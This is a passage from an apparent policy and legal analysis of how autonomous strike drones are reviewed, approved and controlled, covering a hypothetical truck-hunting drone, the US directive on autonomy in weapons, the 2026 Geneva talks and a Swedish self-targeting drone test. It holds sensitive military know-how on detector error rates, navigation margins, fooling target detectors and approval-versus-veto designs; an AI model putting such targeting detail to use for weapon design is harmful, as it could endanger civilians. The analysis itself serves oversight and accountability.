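The risk falls if military trucks are on the road, because the drone may find one first. But a commander can't count on that, and on a road with no military trucks, even a drone with the better detector would strike a civilian vehicle on about one in eight missions. A reviewer probably could not approve the drone for the traffic the buyer specified. With the better detector, the reviewer might approve it for roads where reconnaissance shows that it will meet no more than about ten civilian vehicles. A shorter search also reduces the number it meets. On a road with 120 civilian vehicles an hour, the drone would see ten in five minutes.

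A weapon with a perfect detector could still make an unlawful strike. Armies sell old trucks, so some vehicles of the two targeted truck models may belong to civilians and be carrying grain, and army ambulances may share the same chassis. Testers can't learn this from pictures of trucks alone. The reviewer has to ask intelligence staff how many such trucks are in civilian hands in the region.

The marked area also needs a margin. If the warhead is dangerous out to 40 meters and tests show position errors of up to 60 meters, the boundary has to stay at least 100 meters from the nearest home. That may rule out every stretch of road that runs through a village.

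The availability of a target-lock version also affects whether using the target-selection version is legal. Precautions include choosing a means of attack that reduces civilian harm, so a commander who has both versions and a working link may have to use target lock. A reviewer could limit approval of target selection to situations where jamming makes target lock impractical. In those situations, the drone may be the less harmful option if the commander's alternative is artillery fire on the same road.

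Lawand says such conditions belong in the rules of engagement or operating procedures, and that the reviewer can also require changes to the weapon. Buchan suggests a checklist for an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather but much less accurately at high speed in bad weather. A speed limit in the software would be safer, because a tired crew can overlook a checklist. Other conditions, such as the count of civilian traffic, will always depend on people.

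### Does a known error rate make a weapon indiscriminate?

The law bans indiscriminate weapons outright but sets no error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate. One view is that a weapon's error rate usually limits only where soldiers may use it. The truck hunter is dangerous on a busy road but much less so on one the army has closed to civilians. Wood and colleagues write similarly of military AI in general that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits usually matter more. The wording of Article 36 supports this view because it allows for weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances.

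Under the ICRC's stricter test, soldiers must be able to use the weapon lawfully in all of its normal or expected circumstances. A state that plans to send the truck hunter over ordinary supply roads couldn't pass this test by showing that the drone can be used lawfully over a closed one. In practice, the two views should usually lead to the same decision if the ministry describes the expected use honestly. If it describes a closed road to the reviewer and then issues the drone to every brigade, the approval doesn't cover what the brigades do with it.

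A deeper disagreement concerns the wrong strikes that remain even under good conditions. Suppose 100 missions destroy 60 military trucks and one civilian van. A defender of the weapon could treat the van as incidental harm and weigh it against the trucks. But proportionality concerns civilians harmed by an attack on a military objective, and here the weapon targeted the van itself. The ICRC also treats each selection and strike as a separate attack that must comply with every rule, so 60 lawful strikes can't make up for an unlawful one.

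The defender can reply that the same argument would condemn human pilots, because they also hit vans by mistake, and the law doesn't treat every honest and reasonable mistake as an attack on civilians. That is a good reply, but a commander who has read the review knows the software's error rate in advance, whereas few commanders know their pilots' error rate.

The ICRC regards activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger a strike as an indiscriminate attack in itself, so an army can't make its weapon more lawful by not testing it. The ICRC says the same of activating a weapon when civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger it. If a drone has a 1 percent chance of striking a civilian vehicle on each mission, a commander can reasonably expect that tonight's drone won't strike one, but a ministry that orders thousands of drones can't reasonably expect that none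 of them will. The reviewer should therefore assess the risk across the planned fleet as well as on a single flight.

### Can a model pass if nobody can explain it?

The ICRC argues that using a weapon amounts to firing blindly if its users can't understand, predict or explain its output. It wants a treaty to ban weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Buchan is less absolute but warns that, without a technical explanation, a good test record may reflect "more luck than judgement". Buchan thinks technical experts have to satisfy the reviewer, and that if they don't, the reviewer should reject the weapon or impose strict conditions, such as defensive use only or constant human control.

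The opposing argument is that the law regulates what a weapon does to people and objects, and testers can measure that without understanding every parameter in its model. Similarly, gunners don't know exactly where a particular shell will land, but they know how shells scatter around the aim point, and the law accepts that.

The comparison with shells is only partly valid, because a detector's errors depend on what is in front of the camera, while a shell scatters in much the same way whatever is on the ground. Unlike an old radar-homing missile, a trained model also has no rule that the reviewer can read to predict how it will behave in untested cases. The reviewer should therefore approve it only for conditions close to the tested ones. A model tested on summer roads with cars, buses and tractors might pass for those roads, but not for snow or for a district with buses unlike those in the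 tests.

The answer also depends on what counts as an explanation. The ICRC says that users need to understand the weapon's sensors and target profile and how darkness, weather or enemy deception could affect it. It compares this to knowing whether a bomb is guided by satellite, which an enemy can jam, or by laser, which an enemy can block with smoke. A small detector could meet that standard if its testers have measured those effects, but neither it nor the larger models that might replace it could meet a standard that required a reason for each score.

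The ICRC is more skeptical about complex swarms. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects, because people can predict their behavior only as probabilities. A better objection is that drones that react to one another can get into far more situations than testers can try. Probability alone isn't a sufficient objection, since reviewers know any weapon's performance partly as probabilities.

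### Can anyone review a weapon that keeps learning?

A weapon that changed its own model in flight would be the hardest to approve, because the model choosing the target would no longer be the one the testers measured. Lundgren and Wood conclude that such a weapon almost certainly couldn't go through the testing required before an army may field it. The ICRC agrees in substance and considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if it could apply force in ways its user didn't foresee.

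Lundgren and Wood also warn against defining every autonomous weapon as one that learns, because that would settle the legal argument in advance. Their warning is relevant to small models. The Ukrainian teams that CSIS describes retrain their detectors between missions, which does not require the parameters to change in flight. A reviewer can examine each version, although each retraining raises the question of when a new review is due.

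The distinction between fixed and learning weapons isn't always clear. A tracker that updates its record of the target's appearance during flight is learning in a small way. A reviewer can still approve it, because it starts afresh with each target and testers can run it hundreds of times past similar vehicles. Approval should therefore depend on whether such changes have limits that testers can examine.

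A developer might offer to place fixed limits on a learning model, such as software that keeps the drone inside a set area. The reviewer would have to assume the model might attack anything within those limits. Approval would make sense only where everything the drone could strike is a lawful target, which would be true of a stretch of open sea containing only enemy warships but not of a supply road.

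### Is existing law enough?

Supporters of existing law argue that it already covers these weapons because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to any technology. They say a reviewer can reject or restrict a drone that can't meet those rules. Buchan reports that Israel, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, has called legal reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons.

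The ICRC agrees that the existing rules apply and that they already prohibit some autonomous weapons. But it wants a treaty to add clear limits, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty would let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians and under effective human supervision. Target lock falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, so the version of the truck hunter that uses it would be unaffected. The version that selects its own targets would be illegal under the treaty on any road with civilian traffic, whatever its error rate.

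Critics of the present system also object that outsiders can rarely check how states review weapons. Fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews, according to a 2019 estimate that Buchan cites, and most reviews are secret. Two states could examine the same drone and reach opposite decisions without outsiders noticing. Compliance with a rule against attacking people would be easier for outsiders to check than a classified judgment about error rates.

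A simple rule would also prohibit some attacks that are lawful now. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted on was built as a civilian vehicle, so one could argue that it is a military objective only by use. If so, the ICRC's rule would prohibit an autonomous drone from attacking it even if the drone recognized the gun reliably. A treaty wouldn't remove the need for reviews either, because somebody would still have to check that a drone meant for tanks doesn't attack tractors.

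The ICRC calls its proposed limits "additional and complementary to existing" law in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A reviewer therefore can't yet reject a weapon merely because it targets people, though the ICRC doubts that anyone could use such a weapon in realistic combat without a significant risk of breaking the law. It argues that a ban on such weapons would work best before armies develop them, and says that armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects. Reports of target selection by Russian and Ukrainian drones are weakening that premise.

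The working paper was addressed to government experts preparing for a conference in Geneva on the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The experts' draft would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, and would require testing in realistic and varied conditions. It no longer included an earlier clause that limited targets to objects that are military by nature. During the conference, in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

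However, the conference works by consensus, and it gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia were opposed, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling whether it would be binding. A British reviewer who has to consider likely future law therefore has little reason to expect a binding limit on targets soon, and has to judge the truck hunter by its test results under existing rules.

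## Which governments require approval, and what do their rules leave out?

Most governments rely on ordinary testing and a legal review to decide whether soldiers may use an autonomous weapon, and few publish their procedures. The United States also requires approval from top officials, but only for some weapons that select their own targets. A drone that follows a target picked by an operator doesn't need that approval, even if it runs the same model as one that does.

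### What the US directive requires of every weapon

Ash Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The Department of Defense's January 2023 version covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, so a first-person-view drone without guidance software probably falls outside it. It also excludes mines, so it wouldn't apply to a drone that lands beside a road and waits for a truck if the Pentagon classed that drone as a mine.

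The test requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, probe its software for security flaws and look for unexpected behavior. They must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data. Small models are well suited to this requirement. If a detector mistakes harvesters for armored vehicles, developers may be able to correct it within days.

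If a system changes after its first operational tests, the directive also requires checks that the changes haven't weakened critical safety features. These checks must use automated tools whenever feasible. The Pentagon's test office, which has lost about half its staff, decides how much further testing to order.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Its goal is to reduce wrong engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. Under these rules, two services could each fly the same drone 300 times and record two strikes on civilian vehicles, then reach opposite conclusions about whether that error rate is acceptable.

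### Two approvals for weapons that select targets

Autonomous weapons that need senior review must pass it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must agree each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

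If the Pentagon wanted the hypothetical truck hunter, officials at the first review would see little more than a design and some plans. They would have to verify that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They would also check how the drone stays within its limits on time and area, and whether a preliminary legal review is complete. They could ask why the drone has to select its own targets on a road with up to 300 civilian vehicles an hour. The first review is the best time to ask because the buyer can still change the design cheaply.

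By the second review, the officials should have test results from realistic conditions and a finished legal review. They have to verify that operators understand the drone's limits, that developers can correct bad behavior quickly, and that someone will watch for changes in where and how soldiers use it. But the directive doesn't specify whether, for example, a wrong strike on one mission in eight is acceptable.

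A drone that the Pentagon buys ready-made may get only the second review, because the directive requires both reviews for weapons that the department develops and then fields. The design is finished by the time of that review, so officials can do little except approve, restrict or reject the drone.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. The definition excludes tests, exercises and experiments, but it expressly includes prototypes once they enter operational use. This makes it harder for a commander to exploit the exclusion by calling a combat mission an experiment. An American version of the Crimean trials, in which Ukraine used a self-targeting drone for real strikes, would be very hard to pass off as a test.

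In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The tests and the legal review still apply, because other parts of the directive require them. The directive states no time limit for the waiver, so one granted in the first month of a war could last until the war ends.

### The same model with and without approval

The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if none of its modes is meant to be autonomous. The weapon's software may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, decide when to fire and steer the weapon to impact, as long as the operator chooses which targets to engage.

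The target-lock version of the truck hunter fits this description, but the version that selects its own target doesn't. Both could have the same detector, tracker, computer and warhead, and differ only in a few lines of code that determine whether the weapon waits for the operator.

The table applies the directive to several designs. All of them still need testing and a legal review.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
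|---|---|---|
| Truck hunter with target lock only | No | An operator selects every target |
| Truck hunter that selects its own target | Yes | It can strike without a further human decision |
| Truck hunter with both modes | Yes | One mode is autonomous |
| Interceptor that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base, with an operator who can stop it | No | Exemption for supervised local defense against objects |
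| Similar interceptor that protects an uncrewed vehicle | No | Exemption for supervised defense of such vehicles |
| Jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | No | Exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Under the rule for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, a drone like Azov's Hornet should need senior review if the US military used it. The directive's flow chart is slightly looser than its text because it exempts a weapon that the Pentagon intends to use only as a semi-autonomous one. An official who relied on the chart might therefore exempt a drone with an autonomous mode that soldiers have orders not to use.

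A drone is harder to classify once its tracker loses the target. If the tracker then locks onto a similar truck by mistake, the drone is still semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what the weapon is meant to do. A drone designed to look for a replacement truck would be autonomous, but the directive doesn't define when a search for the lost target becomes target selection.

The exemption for target lock is reasonable as a general rule, because a person has looked at the target, armies have used homing missiles for decades, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials couldn't review every guided munition. But the exemption doesn't depend on how many weapons the Pentagon plans to use. Suppose one service fields 10,000 lock-on drones that attack the wrong target 1 percent of the time, and another fields 50 self-targeting drones that do so 4 percent of the time. If each drone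 attacks once, the first fleet attacks about 100 wrong targets and the second about 2, yet only the second needs senior review. A good revision would also require that review for very large fleets of lock-on drones.

### Has any weapon needed the review?

In 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. It has since said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop, so outsiders can't tell whether that is still true.

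The 2019 statement doesn't show that a human chose every target for American weapons, because supervised defenses can select which incoming missile to shoot at and still be exempt from the review. Developers may also have avoided the review by keeping an operator in the design, in which case the directive influenced weapons even though no one used its main procedure.

Much depends on who decides that a weapon is exempt. The directive calls for a written record of that decision before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a service or agency asks, and a service that wants a drone quickly has a reason not to ask. The Pentagon could at least show whether it uses the procedure by publishing the yearly number of reviews, exemptions and waivers, which would not reveal how any weapon works.

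### The order to rewrite the directive in 90 days

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that, so that the policy keeps up with AI.

A week later, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego 2026). He doubted that the Pentagon could analyze the risks properly in 90 days, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to strikes on American troops, allies and civilians. The United States might also lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country if an accident happened there. He asked whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's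 new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to civilian harm.

Gallego's best argument is that an enemy might cause such an accident on purpose. The enemy could disguise a military truck so that it scored lower than the bus beside it, which would save the truck and produce film of an American drone striking the bus. Longer testing wouldn't rule this out, but it would give testers time to try such disguises.

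Gallego was objecting to changes that nobody had published, and a rewrite could also strengthen the rules. NSPM-11 refers to removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapting commercial or open-source AI. There is a good reason to move quickly, since troops can die when a useful weapon arrives late as well as when a bad one is fielded too early. Developers in Ukraine retrain their detectors as camouflage changes, so a drone that waits a year for approval might arrive with a model that no longer recognizes its targets.

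Under the 2023 directive, a retrained model needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much from those of the approved version that the old approval no longer covers it. Senior officials could therefore speed up updates by approving a range of models at once, such as any detector that looks for the same two truck models on the same kinds of road and passes the same independent test.

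The directive doesn't explain how large a difference has to be. Officials might disagree about whether a detector retrained on 20,000 winter pictures is an ordinary update or a weapon for new surroundings. A revision that settled such cases would help developers and testers. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also favors updating the directive's definitions over replacing them.

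The 90 days ran out on September 3, 2026, but no revised directive seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest known version, but it may no longer be in force, and the exemptions and the waiver may have changed.

Two months after Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, the Pentagon set near-term deadlines for establishing it in an internal memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress could write safeguards into law, which would prevent a defense secretary from changing them alone. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but this is only an early step toward a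 law.

### How other governments review weapons

Fewer than 20 countries were known to review weapons in 2019, including the United States and Israel, which haven't joined the protocol that contains Article 36. The others make up less than about one in nine of the states that Article 36 binds. Some states probably review weapons without announcing it. The low number can't be explained only by how few states design weapons, because states that import weapons must review them too.

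Britain is among the more open governments about its weapons reviews. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine center carry them out, and the ministry has published a description of the process, though not its decisions. Its AI directive, JSP 936, adds testing requirements for trained models. Australia has also described its process publicly. It convened expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and at the 2025 meeting government experts presented their countries' practices. Such meetings can spread good methods, but they depend on states volunteering information about what they do.

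Sweden has reviewed weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol existed, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway also have formal procedures. The Dutch and Swiss include a weapon's targeting sensor in their reviews. A state that doesn't could approve a lock-on drone without examining its model.

Article 36 covers developing and acquiring weapons but doesn't mention giving them away. Germany, which is paying for thousands of Helsing's drones for Ukraine, could argue that the review is Ukraine's job. Ukraine might assume that a German ministry had already checked the drones, but it would still have to do its own review.

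Ukraine and Russia are both parties to the protocol, so both have to review the drones they use against each other. Ukraine's approval process for new drones isn't a legal review. Ukraine may well carry out legal reviews separately, but it doesn't seem to have published how it does so or whether anyone reviewed the drone it tested in Crimea.

Even less is public about Russia. In September 2026, its delegate told other governments that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that states should choose their own methods of human control, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If Russia reviewed the Molniya before sending it to Zaporizhzhia, it hasn't said what conditions the reviewer set.

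### What the Geneva draft requires

Governments have discussed common rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of weapons through separate protocols. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to work on elements of a possible new agreement. The group adopted those elements by consensus on September 4, 2026.

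The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft, shows what the experts had provisionally agreed on testing and review by December 2024. Under the draft, states should review an autonomous weapon's legality before using it, and again after any change that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or attacks targets. They should test it, including in realistic simulations, and make sure that commanders and operators understand its limits. They should also reduce bias in its training data and keep people from trusting it too readily. The weapon shouldn't be able to significantly change its own mission limits without human involvement, for example by learning during a flight.

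The draft would bring frequently retrained detectors under review, because retraining changes how a weapon identifies targets. But, like the US directive, it doesn't define how big a change has to be to require review. It also sets no error rate or minimum number of trials, and it doesn't call for independent testers. It encourages states to share their methods but doesn't require them to. A ministry could therefore follow all of this advice and still approve the truck hunter after 20 flights over one road.

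Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected in March to the word "should", arguing that the section ought to be binding because Article 36 already makes legal reviews an obligation. They may have got part of what they wanted. Hours before the experts adopted their report, Turkey listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used "must", according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

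Turkey then explained that the change would make little difference to it, because "must" only reflects the duties each state already has. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, isn't a party to the protocol that contains Article 36. It added that the report shouldn't oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Without either, another government could still test a finished drone, but only if the owner handed one over.

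According to the conference transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and made fundamental changes at the last minute. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC (2026) had wanted to keep the elements in the draft and add to them.

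### A definition based on what a weapon can do

The September report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, without operator intervention. The group's chair said on record that this description depends on what a system can do, and that the group considered wording based on a system's purpose but did not adopt it.

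The Geneva wording differs from the US exemption, which depends partly on how officials intend the weapon to work. Under that wording, a drone with an autonomous mode would count as autonomous even if its owners never planned to use the mode. It is less clear whether a lock-on drone would count if a software update could add such a mode. It would be sensible to consider only the installed software, because otherwise almost any drone with a detector would count.

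The two approaches agree about groups of targets. The chair explained that soldiers may pick a particular formation, but a weapon counts as autonomous if they give it only a class of targets and it selects which ones to hit. So the version of the truck hunter that searches for any truck of either of two models is autonomous under both approaches. The target-lock version apparently isn't, and a treaty using this definition would leave most of Ukraine's lock-on drones to ordinary weapons reviews.

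In other respects, the wording may cover too much. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that a weapon's parts no longer need to form a fixed unit. If a scout drone's camera supplies an armed drone with targets, the scout might count as part of the weapon and need a legal review, though it carries no explosive. Sari doubts that the experts intended this. Including the scout would make sense if it runs the detector that chooses the target, because a review of the armed drone alone would miss that model.

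### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's 128 member states met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed finishing a draft of a binding protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee suggested 2028 instead, with 15 days of negotiations each year, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

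The plan for a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. But the United States preferred voluntary norms, Russia argued that existing law was enough, and either could block a decision under the CCW's consensus rule. As Løvold describes it, the majority made concessions step by step over Friday night. By about two in the morning, the text no longer included a promise of a binding result, but it still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, both had been removed because Russia objected.

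The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft their instrument. They will recommend whether it should be binding, but the states will decide that only after the drafting ends. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

The Swiss view has some merit, because the experts keep an agreed text and a deadline. But Russia and the United States can each block a binding version in 2028, as they did in 2026, and neither has signaled a change of position. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. States agreed on separate treaties for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither, and they would probably stay out of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons too.

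## How are the weapons controlled and checked after they are fielded?

An approved weapon can still make mistakes that no tester found. Armies can contain some of these mistakes with limits that hold even when the model is wrong, such as confining the weapon to a marked area or disarming the warhead after a set time. The most valuable limits work without a radio link, because enemy jammers often cut the link close to the target.

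### Limits that survive a lost link

| Limit | Does it work after the link is lost? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Yes | It barely restricts where the drone goes |
| Marked area | Yes, while the drone knows its position | Drift, or a false satellite signal |
| Restricted target classes | Yes | The model labels a bus as a truck |
| Monitor for low confidence or a failing sensor | Yes | The model is confident and wrong |
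| Human confirmation | Only for targets confirmed earlier | Poor video or haste |
| Abort command | No | Jamming, or an operator who notices too late |

The time limit is the hardest to defeat because it needs only a clock. But it is crude, since the hypothetical truck-hunting weapon could fly about 42 kilometers at 100 km/h within its 25-minute limit.

A marked area is a much tighter limit, but it depends on navigation. Suppose the area includes a 60-meter margin for position errors, and the drone's position estimate drifts by 2 percent of the distance flown since its last map match. The drift uses up the margin after 3 kilometers, or 108 seconds. The software should therefore disarm the warhead if the drone flies for longer than that without a match, even if its estimated position is still inside the area.

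The list of permitted target classes is only as reliable as the model that applies it. A drone allowed to attack only trucks will still attack a bus that the model labels a truck.

Monitors are meant to catch such errors as they happen. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) combines two safeguards for spacecraft steered by a neural network. A watchdog checks the network's internal activity for signs of worsening performance, and a guardrail enforces fixed limits whatever the network commands.

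Guardrails suit quantities that instruments can measure, such as position and time. No instrument measures whether a vehicle is civilian, so a guardrail against hitting civilians would need another model, which could also be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues address how software acts and leave checking perception to later work, but a detector's errors begin in perception.

A strike drone can break off its attack when the picture blurs, frames arrive late or the target's confidence score drops sharply, but only if it has enough time. If fog hides the target half a second before impact, a drone flying at 100 km/h has 14 meters left, which is too little to turn away. The software may still be able to disarm the warhead.

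### Approval or veto?

Some drones attack only if an operator approves the target, and others attack unless an operator objects. The two designs look alike while the communications link to the operator works. If jamming cuts the link, a drone that needs approval holds fire, but one that allows a veto goes ahead with the attack because no objection can reach it.

Suppose the software would choose a wrong target on 5 of 100 flights, operators catch 60 percent of the mistakes they can review, and jamming cuts the link before the decision on half of all flights. If the drones attack unless an operator vetoes the strike, there would be 3.5 wrong strikes on average. If they attack only with an operator's approval, there would be 1, but the unit would also lose half of its attacks on valid targets. An army that bought autonomous drones to get through jamming will be strongly tempted to choose the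 veto.

Both designs get weaker as each operator handles more drones. The drone company Auterion claims that one operator guided three armed drones to three separate targets at the same time on a Florida range in January 2026 (*Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, Inside Unmanned Systems). If three targets needed approval within the same 12 seconds, an operator would have 4 seconds for each.

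### The Swedish test

In January 2026, a drone chose and struck its own target at a three-day event held by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors in Karlskoga, Sweden. Scaleout Systems, a Swedish start-up, supplied the software. People defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed the start button, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar article. The drone also relied on a map that a human had drawn, according to the TechRadar headline (Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

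The drone found several objects on snowy ground, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by throughout and could have vetoed the strike, but did not step in.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the software, which ran a very small detector on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano. The detector took about 30 milliseconds per frame, during which the drone flew 60 centimeters. The software estimated each vehicle's position and ranked the vehicles with a weighted score. If the drone lost sight of its target, it flew to the last known position and looked again.

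The position estimate has a weakness that matters for marked areas. The software works out distance from the known size of each class of vehicle:

distance = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ width in the image.

If a drone estimates distance from a target's apparent size and mistakes a 5-meter van for a 10-meter missile launcher, it will place the van at twice its actual distance. A van 200 meters ahead in a village could appear to be 400 meters ahead in an open field. A limit based on the target's estimated position would therefore fail just when the drone had mislabeled the target. A monitor might catch the error, because the estimated position of a parked van would shift as the drone approached.

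Scaleout reports that its position estimates came within 1 to 2 meters of the true position. The test also showed that a small computer can handle the whole sequence from detection to attack. It showed much less about control:

- The link stayed up. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, has "zero external comms" in the headline, but InternetUA reports a continuous connection. The software may not have needed the link, but the test didn't show how the drone behaves when it fails.
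- The drone probably had satellite positioning. Scaleout writes of flying without GPS help but later lists GPS drift among the sources of error. The test is therefore weak evidence that the drone would stay inside its map under jamming.
- It is unclear whether the label was right. Scaleout lists three target types, which are a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The engineering vehicle may have stood in for one of them. If it didn't, the celebrated hit was a classification error.
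- There is no error rate. One hit in one attempt would be consistent with a true hit rate as low as 5 percent. Scaleout concedes that heavy fog challenged its detector but gives no score, and it doesn't mention civilian vehicles or decoys.

InternetUA notes that BAE's press release did not mention the hit. BAE was developing a loitering munition called ALMA with Scaleout and others, and Nordic Defence Sector's *how the industrial giants will scale up* still describes ALMA as a concept. A finished munition would need its own tests.

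A reviewer should also check that the software has a minimum score below which it attacks nothing, because the ranking always puts some vehicle first, even on a road with nothing worth attacking. Scaleout says the drone can switch to a higher-ranked target mid-mission. If an operator approved the earlier target, the switch should require a new approval.

### Updates within a day

Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, argues in Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) that models lose relevance without updates because threats and landscapes change. That is true, but developers will therefore change a model most often when its old test results are least useful.

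Scaleout uses federated learning, in which units train copies of a model on their own pictures and share only the changes to its parameters. A central program combines the changes and sends the new model back to every unit. Scaleout promises to adapt a model from desert to city within a day, according to Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026).

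The changes are usually combined by averaging them, weighted by the number of pictures. If one battalion trains on 9,000 pictures of open fields and another on 1,000 pictures of a town, the fields count nine times as much. The combined model may improve overall but get worse in the town. No unit has used the combined model before it arrives, and Scaleout advertises that updates can reach whole swarms "without manual intervention". Someone should hold any update to a weapon until it has passed a test.

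### Which changes should trigger a review?

The US directive and the Geneva draft both tie new reviews to significant changes without defining them. The table suggests a more specific rule.

| Change | What to retest | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| New target class | False alarms on similar civilian objects, then attack flights | Yes |
| New sensor | Detection at each distance, navigation and delay | Yes, if it changes what the weapon can recognize or where it can fly |
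| Retraining for the same targets and region | Old and new models on the same unseen pictures, plus a few flights | Only if errors exceed the approved limits |
| New compression | Every class and condition on the onboard computer | Only if errors exceed the approved limits |
| New region | Local civilian vehicles, terrain and maps | Yes, unless the approval already covers it |
| Module that adds target selection | The whole weapon | Yes |

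Moving from desert to city would count as a new region even if the software adapted perfectly, because a city has more civilian traffic.

Full reviews of every update would take a lot of staff time. In an invented example, a developer issues 26 updates a year. A team needs 50 working days for a full retest and legal review, 15 for a partial retest, and 3 for a quick comparison on stored pictures with a few flights.

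| Type of update | Number a year | Team-days if each gets a full review | Team-days if the review fits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine retraining | 20 | 1,000 | 60 |
| New compression | 4 | 200 | 60 |
| New target class or region | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 26 | 1,300 | 220 |

At $5,000 per team-day, full reviews would cost $6.5 million a year, or $650 per drone for a fleet of 10,000. Graded reviews would cost $110 per drone, which is more than the $50 to $100 price of The Fourth Law's lock-on module but affordable for a weapon that may be flying over civilians. For a fleet of 500, full reviews would cost $13,000 per drone and graded reviews $2,200, so small buyers have a good reason to share test results, though each must still do its own legal review.

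The delay is an even stronger argument against reviewing everything in full. If a new version came out every two weeks, four more would be out before a 50-working-day review of the first ended. Soldiers would be flying an outdated model or, more likely, ignoring the process.

Graded reviews can miss the combined effect of small changes. Twenty updates that each alter 1 percent of a model's answers could together alter up to a fifth of them. Testers should compare each version with the last one that had a full review, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

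### What a one-way drone can leave behind

Much of the evidence about a strike can be kept off the drone. Before launch, the ground station can save the mission file, the marked area, the target list, the thresholds and the operator's commands. It can also save a hash of the model, a short code computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. Scaleout claims in *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* to record a hash for every model version across a fleet. If one version turns out to attack buses, the army can use these records to identify and recall the drones that carry it.

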